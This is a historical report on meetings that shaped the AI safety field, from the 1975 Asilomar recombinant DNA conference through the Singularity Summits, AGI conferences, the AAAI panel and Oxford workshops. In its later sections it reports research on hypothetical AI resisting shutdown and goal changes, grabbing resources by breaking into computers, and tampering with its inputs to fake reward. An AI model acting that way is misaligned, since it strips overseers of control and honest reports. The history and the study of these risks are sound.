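# Conferences and convenings that shaped the AI safety field

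## What can a meeting do for a research field, and how could anyone tell?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Around 2000, a handful of people worried that researchers might one day build machines more capable than humans, and that these machines would not act well toward people unless someone worked out how to make them do so. The field grew out of that worry. In July 2000, three of these people founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax filings gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Few established AI researchers took the idea seriously at the time.

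From 2006 onward, people who shared the worry organised meetings to find allies, win over established researchers, agree on principles and start research. Funders and nonprofits call a meeting a convening when it is meant to produce something beyond the talks themselves, such as an agreement, a network or a research agenda. Most of these meetings were also field-building, which means trying to increase the number, quality or standing of people who study a problem rather than working on the problem directly.

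Five kinds of meeting have mattered. A public summit features well-known speakers and is open to anyone who buys a ticket; the Singularity Institute ran one every year from 2006 to 2012. In a small research workshop, perhaps ten people spend several days on a shared set of technical problems. An invitation-only consensus conference gathers influential people in the hope that they will endorse a common text. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, held the two best-known ones on AI, in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017, and the government summits and scientists' dialogues since 2023 mostly follow the same pattern. "Workshop" can also mean a one-day specialist event attached to a large academic conference, where researchers submit papers and present them to whoever attends. The fifth kind is the community conference, such as EA Global, where attendees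 spend much of their time in one-to-one conversations. EA Global serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good.

### Five ways to have an effect

A meeting can bring collaborators together. In the autumn of 1972, the biochemist Herbert Boyer and the geneticist Stanley Cohen had a chance to talk at a conference in Honolulu on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. Boyer's laboratory had an enzyme that cut DNA at precise points, and Cohen worked on plasmids. Within a few months, they had spliced two plasmids together and put the result into living bacteria (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Evidence of this effect would be joint work between people who had not worked together before, ideally dated soon after the meeting.

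A meeting can also spread ideas. If it does, people who attended should start using a concept or citing a paper sooner than similar people who did not attend.

A subtler effect of a meeting is to change what researchers believe about each other. A scientist may worry about a risk in private and assume that colleagues would laugh. When respected people voice the worry in one room, each of them learns that the others share it and that the others now know it is shared. Evidence of this effect would be a change in what people will say in public, as seen in signed statements, interviews, or surveys taken before and after the meeting.

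A meeting can also create norms, or shared expectations about what researchers ought to do. A published text is weak evidence of a norm, because signing it takes little effort. The Future of Life Institute counts 5,720 signatures on its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). These show assent, but to find out whether a norm exists, one has to look at how researchers behave.

Money and jobs leave the clearest records. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* lists a first grants programme of $7 million for AI safety research in 2015, the year of the Puerto Rico conference. Grant records include dates, amounts and recipients, but they don't show whether the donor had decided to give before the meeting.

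### The 1975 Asilomar conference

The organisers of AI meetings have often looked back to a February 1975 meeting of biologists about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine genes from bacteria with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object that the hybrid might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that part of the work.

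Alarm spread more widely in June 1973, when Boyer described the new splicing method at a conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire. That afternoon, two researchers from Cambridge asked the chairs for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour, the remaining participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the problem and to publish their request. This is an example of the spread of an idea, one of the five effects, and the evidence for it is a dated letter in *Science* that names the talks that prompted it.

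The Academy turned to Berg, who met a few colleagues for one day in April 1974. The meeting led to a letter that July with eleven signatures. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself independently. The letter also urged caution with other animal DNA, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. Its signers conceded they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

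The letter had little data behind it, so much of its influence came from who signed it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* points out that Boyer and Cohen, whose own technique was in question, signed although they were not on the planning committee. The signatures showed other biologists that leading people in the field shared the concern. One of those biologists, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum that included a pledge to stop experiments already under way in Curtiss's laboratory. Not everyone was persuaded, and Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained to *Nature* that the statement was pompous, but the moratorium held. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

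The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. Fredrickson counts about 150 molecular biologists, about 90 of them American, while *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) gives 140 scientists. Berg took suggestions for the guest list and made the final choice. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

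Three working groups brought proposals, which the scientists discussed in a disorderly way. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter seven months earlier, but now wanted the moratorium lifted without the restrictions that one group proposed. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and liability to the scientists, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say on laboratory rules. Fredrickson judged that this united the scientists. The organisers wrote a draft statement overnight and presented it the next morning. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, asked who supported ending the pause and continuing work with safeguards, and nearly every hand went up. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called a vote on the whole text. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen, who had also signed the letter. Cohen protested that the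 final wording was not available to read.

That vote showed everyone present which positions the field's leaders would publicly support. It is a weaker measure of their private views, because voters could see each other's hands and were about to break for lunch.

What the vote approved was a norm, and a specific one. Berg and four fellow organisers published it that June as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its central principle was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk, on a scale of four levels:

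- Minimal risk called for ordinary good practice, such as laboratory coats and no food at the bench.
- Low risk added limits on access and a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth.
- Moderate risk required gloves, negative air pressure, and host bacteria and carrier DNA that multiply poorly outside the laboratory.
- High risk meant airlocks, showers on the way out, treatment of waste, and rigorously tested hosts and carriers.

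Some experiments were to be postponed entirely, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning toxin genes. An inspector could check compliance with most of these rules by visiting a laboratory, but could not check a principle such as "AI should benefit everyone" that way.

The meeting contributed directly to the weakened bacteria and carriers, which the scientists called biological containment. Brenner led a session on the idea on the second afternoon. That night a group of specialists in viruses that infect bacteria stayed up late, and by morning they had designed a safer carrier on paper. The meeting matched collaborators and spread an idea within a day.

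The last step tied the norm to federal funding. The day after the conference, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. On 23 June 1976 the agency replaced it with detailed guidelines, which it described as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH 1976). The guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. Because NIH funded the great majority of recombinant DNA projects, it could enforce the rules by withholding money, as the National Library of Medicine notes. At the AI meetings, money has mostly been an inducement rather than a threat.

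### The attribution problem

Asilomar's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the meeting, may be smaller than that sequence suggests. NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974, four months before the meeting. In January 1975 a British working party reported to Parliament that the research could continue under suitable containment. European biologists had been arguing about the hazards since at least the summer of 1971, when, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people discussed them at a summer school in Sicily. Some set of guidelines would probably have appeared by 1976 or 1977 anyway. The meeting's contribution was more likely to speed up the rules (interim ones came within a day), end the moratorium in an orderly way, and push for biological containment.

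Even that estimate comes from people with a stake in the conference, though organisers usually know more about their event than anyone else does. Berg organised it, and Donald Fredrickson, who wrote the fullest account of it, was the NIH director who issued the guidelines. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, puts the public's trust first among the achievements, but Fredrickson describes about five years of recrimination afterwards, with town meetings, draft bills and attempts to stop the research in court. Legislators passed none of the bills, which might reflect trust in the scientists, or might only mean that NIH's rules had made a law seem unnecessary.

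The safety record does not show whether the meeting made a difference either. Berg reports hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health and accepts that those who saw no danger in 1975 were right. If they were, the containment rules do not explain the absence of accidents.

Meetings are also subject to selection effects, because the people in the room differ from the people they are taken to represent. Berg invited experts in the science, most of whom wanted to get back to work. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who voted against the statement, regretted the absence of ecologists. Science for the People demanded public participation in the decision in an open letter, which the conference never formally discussed. Critics including Blue and Hogan see this as a flaw in the whole model. A consensus among such guests is good evidence of their own views,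 but weaker evidence of the views of biologists in general, let alone the public.

The same distortion affects claims about careers. Someone who applies to a conference on AI safety and takes a job in the field a year later was probably already interested. Measuring the conference's effect requires a comparison group of similar people who did not attend. Researchers have occasionally found one for ordinary academic conferences, for instance when a storm cancelled the event.

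Other events can also influence a field around the time of a meeting. The Puerto Rico conference took place in January 2015, during a period of rapid progress in machine learning and six months after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a widely read book on AI risk. Any of the three could have made researchers more concerned that year.

Confidentiality makes all this harder to check. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there, so people can try out a view without having to defend it in the press. The Future of Life Institute set stricter rules for its 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes an event without journalists, where nobody would share a talk or remark without the speaker's permission, and *Slides online from The Future of AI* adds that the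 organisers kept the meeting out of public view until it was over. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting taped their sessions and deposited the recordings in an archive. Historians can therefore reconstruct who objected to what at Asilomar, but for Puerto Rico they depend largely on what the participants chose to publish.

### The meetings in order

Attendance figures are approximate. The one for Puerto Rico comes from the names under the group photograph.

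| Year | Meeting and place | Organiser | Size | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Conference on recombinant DNA, Asilomar, California | Paul Berg and colleagues, for the National Academy of Sciences | 140–150 scientists | Containment recommendations |
| 2006–2012 | Singularity Summits, San Francisco Bay Area and New York | Singularity Institute (now MIRI) | Hundreds a year | Public talks |
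| 2008 | First conference on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do), Memphis | Ben Goertzel and colleagues | Roughly 100 | Academic proceedings |
| 2009 | Panel on long-term AI futures, Asilomar | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | About two dozen | Short report |
| 2012–2016 | Research workshops, mostly Berkeley | MIRI | Usually under 20 | Technical papers |
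| 2015 | The Future of AI, San Juan, Puerto Rico | FLI | About 80 | Open letter and research priorities |
| 2015 onward | EA Global, San Francisco, London and elsewhere | Centre for Effective Altruism | Hundreds to over 1,000 | Personal contacts |
| Mid-2010s onward | Safety workshops at machine learning conferences, various cities | Changing teams of researchers | Dozens to hundreds | Papers and talks |
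| 2017 | Beneficial AI, Asilomar | FLI | Over 100 | 23 principles |
| 2023 onward | AI summits, Bletchley Park, then Seoul, Paris and New Delhi | Host governments | 100–150 at the first | Declarations and company commitments |
| 2023 onward | International Dialogues on AI Safety, Britain, China and Italy | Safe AI Forum and partners | A few dozen | Consensus statements |

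## What did the Singularity Summits of 2006 to 2012 achieve?

According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the Singularity Institute founded the Summit, a conference on the future of technology, with inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and PayPal co-founder and venture capitalist Peter Thiel.

The founders used "the Singularity" in different senses. In a statement that Yudkowsky (2006) circulated in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Kurzweil used it to mean a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. *The Singularity Wars*, a supporter's account from 2013, explains that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders and its main researcher, preferred the narrower meaning of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design, gets better at improving it, and soon far surpasses humans. Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford*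 (2006), an events listing, gave a third meaning, the point past which present models of the future stop being reliable.

The choice between Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's views affects which talks belong at a conference. Kurzweil sees AI as one of several accelerating technologies, so on his view a talk on genomics fits as well as a talk on AI. Yudkowsky thinks nearly everything depends on how the first self-improving AI behaves.

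The institute's stated purpose was research, but it had very few researchers. Until 2004 it consisted of Yudkowsky alone, and by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Tyler Emerson became executive director in 2004 and oversaw its move from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. A conference there could attract donors and recruits and lend the institute some standing. *The Singularity Wars* describes the Summit as the institute's main publicity tool, because famous speakers gave "tacit endorsement for SI's seriousness, if not its views" by agreeing to appear.

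### Stanford, 13 May 2006

The first Summit lasted one day and was free. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches about minds and computers, hosted it in the university's Memorial Auditorium. When Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* called the institute the main force behind the event, Emerson wrote in to say that this was only partly accurate and that the Summit was a Stanford event the institute co-sponsored. The other co-sponsors included Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website, a biotechnology company and the Stanford Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death.

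Thiel was already a patron of the institute. According to Timelines Wiki, he matched up to $100,000 in donations to it between December 2005 and February 2006, then joined its board of advisors. He and Emerson moderated at Stanford.

The hall had about 1,800 seats, so at most about that many people attended. The speakers were more varied than the sponsors. Nick Bostrom talked about AI and existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, appearing from Maine on a life-size 3D display, gave a talk called "Being good enough". Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist with doubts about the whole Singularity scenario, tried to "muse rationally" about it. Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, mostly described its self-driving car. The blog post *Is the singularity near?* (2006) rated Thrun's talk among the day's three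 best but noted that it had little to do with the Singularity.

The *San Francisco Chronicle* ran a story the day before the first Summit. The Associated Press covered the second, in 2007, and NPR ran a piece that December.

### The series and its programme

Later Summits usually lasted two days and had about 25 speakers, and they were no longer free. At the 2009 Summit in New York, a weekend ticket cost $498 and more than 800 people came, as Myers (2009) reported in the *Forbes* article *Machine Intelligence*. MIRI also gives "over 800" as the usual attendance. If 800 people had all paid full price, ticket sales would have come to about $400,000, before the cost of the hall and the speakers' travel. The real figure was surely lower, but even half of $400,000 would have exceeded the $100,000 that Thiel had offered to match.

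The table sets one talk on AI risk from each year, judged by its title, beside another from the same programme.

| Date | City | A talk on AI risk | Another talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford | Yudkowsky, "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion" | Eric Drexler on molecular manufacturing |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | Yudkowsky, "The Challenge of Friendly AI" | Peter Thiel on financial markets |
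| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | None evident from the titles | Esther Dyson on personal genomics |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | Anna Salamon, "Shaping the intelligence explosion" | Aubrey de Grey on ending ageing |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | David Hanson, "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I." | Brian Litt on brain–machine interfaces |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | Yudkowsky, "Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence" | Dmitry Itskov on a Russian immortality project |
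| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | Luke Muehlhauser, "The Singularity, Promise and Peril" | Steven Pinker on the history of violence |

"Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for advanced AI that reliably acts well toward people, was never the main subject of the Summits. The 2006 programme had eleven talks, not counting introductions and panels. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's were plainly about the dangers of advanced AI or how to steer it. Three more touched on these topics, including Kurzweil's, in which he asked whether the change would be gradual or sudden and how humans would stay in control.

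Only one of the sixteen sessions in 2012, Muehlhauser's, was clearly about safety. Stuart Armstrong's session on how people predict AI was close to the subject, and a few others may have been close too. Temple Grandin spoke on different ways of thinking, Linda Avey on personal genomics, and Daniel Kahneman took questions about the psychology of judgement. The institute's list for that year has no talk by Yudkowsky. Judging by titles, which are a crude measure, the share of safety talks fell from roughly a fifth to a sixteenth.

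### Recruits, donors, press and academics

There is little sign that the Summits brought in researchers. Timelines Wiki credits much of the institute's recruitment to LessWrong, the online forum about reasoning that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Many of the institute's visiting fellows had first come across it there. Commenters on *The Singularity Wars* likewise name several people who arrived through the institute's writings about AI.

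The link to donors is also weak, and in the two clearest cases the donations came first. Thiel was giving before the first Summit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, joined another donor in matching up to $125,000 of gifts in the winter of 2010–11, and first appeared on a Summit programme the following October. At least four of the major donors of 2013 had discovered the institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. One past donor found it bizarre that the institute gave stage time to people who disagreed with it, and expected to give more once the Summit ended.

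The Summits got press attention, including a cover story in *Time*, but the coverage often had little to do with safety. In a *Forbes* article on the 2009 event, Myers reported that a talk on self-driving cars was a crowd favourite and that Kurzweil took the stage to wild applause. The institute's president, Michael Vassar, warned that people after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish". *Forbes* illustrated the article with a slideshow titled "The Transhumanists Arrive". Myers also quoted Ariel Rabkin, a Berkeley computer science doctoral student who had not attended, as saying that colleagues never mentioned the Singularity and "don't think about it".

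The institute got many academics to speak at the Summits, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. The Summits may also have helped bring the institute's ideas into the standard AI textbook. Peter Norvig, the textbook's co-author, spoke at the 2007 Summit, where Yudkowsky gave his talk on Friendly AI. The next edition, in December 2009, was the first to mention both Yudkowsky and Friendly AI. But Yudkowsky had also published on the subject in an academic collection in 2008, and Norvig or his co-author Stuart Russell may simply have read that.

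### DeepMind's first investor

Demis Hassabis, a London neuroscientist, spoke at the 2010 Summit about "a new approach to AGI", and Shane Legg spoke about measuring intelligence. That year they and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, which became Google's leading AI laboratory. Thiel was its first major investor.

The best evidence that the Summit connected Hassabis and Legg to Thiel comes from Yudkowsky and Hassabis, who were both involved. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that the institute introduced Hassabis and Legg to "their first major funder" at a conference it had organised. Hassabis has confirmed that the approach was deliberate, telling the *New York Times*, "I was preparing for that meeting for a year" (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). That report, *Ego, fear and money*, credits Yudkowsky with the introduction and places the meeting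 at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house, where Hassabis, once among the world's best young chess players, planned to use chess to start a conversation.

*DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson, gives a fuller version. It reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Summit, and that the talk was an "alibi" for a minute with Thiel. Most of Hodson's sources were anonymous, and Hassabis declined to be interviewed. The accounts differ over whether the key encounter happened at the conference or at the house. A party around the Summit weekend would reconcile them, and is consistent with the newspaper's date of about summer 2010.

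Thiel and his firm put in £1.4 million, out of a total that Hodson gives as £2 million. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn wrote that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company, correcting accounts that sometimes describe him as a founding investor.

Without the Summit, DeepMind would probably still have found money, but later or in smaller amounts. There is a smaller chance that it would never have started. Hassabis was determined to reach Thiel, and the founders already had a connection to Yudkowsky, who knew Thiel, so an email introduction might have been enough. But few investors cared about AI in 2010. According to a *Book review* of a biography of Hassabis, Thiel liked DeepMind partly because backing it was a contrarian bet, and he had stopped investing by late 2012 because it had become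 too expensive and mainstream.

Yudkowsky and Soares now list the introduction among effects they regard "with ambivalence or regret". They think the race to build superhuman AI is heading for disaster, and DeepMind helped to start it. Elon Musk invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology, but lost that connection when Google bought the company in 2014. He co-founded OpenAI the following year, partly in response, according to Metz and colleagues.

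In 2010, though, helping a careful builder of AI did not obviously conflict with the institute's aims. Its mission that year included developing "the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in 2008 it had backed OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Some people in the field still think the result was good, because DeepMind's founders took the risks seriously and whoever led the field in their place might not have. The founders made Google agree to keep their technology out of military use and to put AGI under an independent ethics board. That board first met in August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale.

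In this episode, a meeting brought collaborators together, as the Honolulu plasmid conference did for Boyer and Cohen. The organisers had little control over who ended up working together. A conference about superhuman AI attracts people who fear it, people who want to build it, and some who do both. Thiel, who helped fund the Summits, told the 2009 audience that the bigger worry was the Singularity taking too long to arrive.

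### The sale in December 2012

Singularity University, a school for emerging technologies that Kurzweil helped found in 2008, announced on 6 December 2012 that it had acquired the Summit. According to *The Singularity Wars*, the school paid for the whole "Singularity" brand. The institute renamed itself MIRI on 30 January 2013.

The two organisations had been easy to confuse, though they shared little beyond the word "Singularity" and a connection to Kurzweil, who was nominally on the institute's board until 2010. One commenter who had seen the minutes reported that, because of a misunderstanding with Emerson, Kurzweil did not know he was on the board for most of that time.

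Muehlhauser, by then executive director, wrote in the 2013 review that the institute made the change because "enough outreach and movement-building had been done" for it to concentrate on research. It put its effort into small mathematical workshops, and the decision lasted about a decade. MIRI (2025) describes a more recent return to warning the public and policymakers, with a bestselling book instead of a conference.

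### Did the Summits help or hurt the subject?

Supporters can argue that the Summits built the first community around AI risk. For years they were the only large, regular event where people with that worry could expect to meet each other. AGI researchers had their own conferences from 2008, but those were smaller and more technical. The Summits' speakers included many people who mattered later. Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, for example, both spoke in 2011 and helped found FLI in 2014. Timelines Wiki also treats EA Global as continuing the Summit's themes.

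This is plausible, but appearing on the same programme is weak evidence that people met there, let alone that they would not have met otherwise. The recruitment record suggests that Yudkowsky's writing was the stronger influence. A participant in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* says that Kurzweil's vision never caught on in the way Yudkowsky's did, although Kurzweil was the bigger draw at the Summits.

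The case against the Summits is that they tied AI risk to transhumanism and made it easy to dismiss. A computer scientist who first heard about AI risk between talks on immortality and brain implants had reason to group it with those topics. Kurzweil's predictions added to the problem. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, notes that this has not come true. After seven years of Summits, AI researchers and outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom were still divided. A speaker in the podcast episode *The Scouts* recalls that around 2014 the two groups mostly did not talk, and that each thought the other crazy or reckless.

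The association probably did some harm, but it was not the only obstacle and perhaps not the largest. The leading researchers Muehlhauser approached in 2013 complained most often that the institute's work was not formal or clear enough. It had published only a few somewhat technical papers in its first twelve years, so a sympathetic professor would have found little to build on. A more sober conference would not have fixed that, but spending the Summits' time and money on research instead might have.

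The word "singularity" has since come back into favor. In 2026, Hassabis told a Stanford audience that people would look back and see they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) describes other leading developers talking in the same way.

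## How did AI risk enter academic meetings before 2015?

The Singularity Summits presented the dangers of advanced AI to paying audiences, but researchers mostly persuade each other through papers, conference talks and committees. AI risk entered those settings in three ways between 2006 and 2014. People who wanted to build human-level AI started their own conference, the main American society for AI research appointed a panel, and philosophers in Oxford organised meetings on how machine intelligence might affect the world.

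### A conference for people building AGI

On 20 and 21 May 2006, a week after the first Summit, a small group met in North Bethesda, Maryland, for a workshop on artificial general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, who ran an AI company called Novamente, helped organise it. In *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, the blogger LaBlogga (2006) complained that people at the two events mostly worked alone, lacked a common vocabulary, and preferred theory to action.

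Goertzel wanted a larger, more formal meeting. In April 2007, he emailed an invitation, *ANNOUNCEMENT* (Goertzel, 2007), to a first full conference at the University of Memphis in March 2008, which he hoped would help turn AGI into a coherent field. Stan Franklin of Memphis chaired it, and Pei Wang of Temple University edited the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence 2008*, with Franklin and Goertzel. In the preface, the editors recall that AI researchers had set out to build thinking machines, found this harder than expected, and gradually turned to specific tasks in narrow domains. They wanted to return to the original goal.

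Most AI researchers did not join them. Earlier researchers had promised human-level machines within a few decades and failed, so anyone with a reputation to protect had reason to stick to narrower problems. Many also thought human-level machines were remote or impossible. In 2006, 123 people at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of the field, voted on how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

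The AGI conference's ties to futurism probably put off other researchers. Natasha Vita-More, a prominent transhumanist, and Bruce Klein, who had worked for Novamente and the Singularity Institute, helped with a workshop that followed the Memphis meeting. Still, some established researchers took part. John Laird published a paper there on Soar, a long-running project to model the mind in software, and Peter Stone, who would soon sit on the AI society's panel, co-wrote another.

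The organisers of AGI-08 largely kept safety out of the main programme. Judging by their titles, only one of the 41 conference papers, Ronald Arkin's on keeping armed robots within ethical limits, was clearly about controlling a machine's behaviour. Most other discussion of safety took place in the workshop afterwards. Its nine papers included Hugo de Garis's "The Artilect War" and a proposal by Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj for stages of ethical development in AGI systems.

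At that workshop, Steve Omohundro also presented "The Basic AI Drives", probably the most influential safety paper of the series. He later posted a transcript of the talk (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Omohundro argues that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better at it if it stays switched on, acquires resources and stops others from changing the goal. A capable system would therefore tend to do these things even if nobody had programmed it to, unless its designers took steps to prevent them.

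The organisers of the second conference, in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2009, again left the future of AI to a workshop afterwards. According to Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter (2009), in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, the organisers received 67 submissions and accepted 33 as full papers.

Safety had entered the main proceedings by 2011, when the AGI conference met on Google's campus in Mountain View, California. The dblp bibliography's page *AGI 2011* lists two papers by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring at the front of the volume. In one, they consider idealised agents that can tamper with their own inputs, and conclude that an agent built to maximise reward would feed itself false signals of success. *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011), in the same volume, argued that reward-maximising machines would work at cross-purposes to people, and proposed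 agents that start out uncertain about what to value and use their observations as evidence about it.

The subject remained marginal, though. At AGI 2012 the following year, most people presented designs for minds rather than ways to control them. Of the 38 papers dblp lists for the conference, only two have titles that are plainly about safety, both by Bill Hibbard. Counting titles misses some relevant work, such as Abram Demski's paper on assigning probabilities to logical statements, a problem that MIRI's researchers also studied.

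### The AAAI panel at Asilomar

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) was much closer to the centre of the field. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society. Horvitz and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, led the study's 25-member panel, which also included Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken at the first Summit.

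AAAI asked the panel to consider when machines might match or surpass human abilities, respond to worries about losing control of them, and examine whether researchers needed guidelines. In the panel's remit, AAAI cited the statistician I. J. Good, who had described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, and promised a report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

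David McAllester chaired the panel's subgroup on the pace of progress and the control of AI, Milind Tambe chaired the one on nearer-term disruption, and David Waltz chaired the one on ethics and law. The panel met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009, after several months of emails and phone calls. The group photograph shows nineteen members.

In their August 2009 interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman wrote that there was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and drawing their attention to shorter-term problems. But panelists agreed that research into understanding and verifying what complex systems might do was valuable, and some wanted a better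 definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

The other subgroups discussed more practical concerns, such as privacy, software that could explain its reasoning, and who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake. They also imagined malware that would learn about its victims over a long period and then secretly act against them. The chairs knew of no such attack but advised starting work on defences.

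Horvitz and Selman picked Asilomar partly for its association with the biologists' 1975 meeting, and hoped to write something as crisp as the biologists' statement. They considered the comparison limited because the biologists had met during a moratorium, after a sudden technical advance, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought any sense of urgency came from outsiders, and the report mentions a forthcoming film of Kurzweil's book on the singularity.

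That remark about slow progress is the closest the report comes to an argument against an intelligence explosion. The subgroup wanted scientists to share "the rationale for the overall comfort" they felt, but the chairs did not set that rationale out. This may be partly because Bostrom, Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Goertzel were not on the panel, so nobody who had argued at length for the opposite view could press the members for reasons. The report is good evidence of what 25 leading researchers thought in 2009, but it gives little of their reasoning.

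The panel's chairs and six members presented the findings on 15 July 2009 at IJCAI, the field's main international conference. AAAI still links to the interim report as the panel's report.

The study's one lasting product was a long-running successor, which Horvitz proposed to Stanford in early 2014 and Stanford accepted that June. His founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), traced the new project to the AAAI panel and listed eighteen topics, including loss of control. The tone had changed since 2009, and Horvitz now asked, without answering, whether disaster was possible, what paths might lead to it, and what research would help. But he also predicted that delays in using AI would continue to outweigh the concerns people had voiced about it, and suggested that studies might calm anxieties by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible.

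### Builders and worriers in Oxford

Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, already took AI risk seriously and wanted to make studying it academically respectable. In January 2011 they held a conference called Winter Intelligence. About 85 people attended, judging by the response rate to a survey there, including philosophers, roboticists and people in business.

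A bigger opportunity came in December 2012, when the fifth AGI conference met at St Anne's College, Oxford, alongside a new conference on the impacts and risks of AGI. Müller, one of the organisers, wrote in the editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) that the AGI community had proposed the link and that the vast majority of its attendees came to both. The call for papers (ISPR, *Call*, 2012) invited papers on how to predict the effects of superintelligent machines and whether researchers could develop workable methods of controlling them. The Singularity Institute offered $1,000 for the best paper on safety at either conference.

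The organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions after double-blind review. The accepted submissions and two keynote talks, by Omohundro and the security expert Bruce Schneier, led to a journal issue of nine articles. The contributors disagreed about several things.

One question was whether a machine's goals would stay good as it improved itself. Goertzel described an architecture that might keep its original, benevolent goals as it became more intelligent. Omohundro argued that even a chess program could be dangerous if it were capable enough, because it might rob banks or break into computers to get money and computing power that would help it win. He wanted mathematical proofs that a system was safe before anyone relied on it.

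They also disagreed about whether intelligence would make a machine moral. Drawing on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, András Kornai argued that a sufficiently rational and autonomous agent would necessarily come to understand what is moral. If so, builders would mainly need to make the machine rational enough. Miles Brundage thought the nature of ethics itself seriously limited attempts to give machines an ethics. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov suggested that machines could learn their values from more mature systems.

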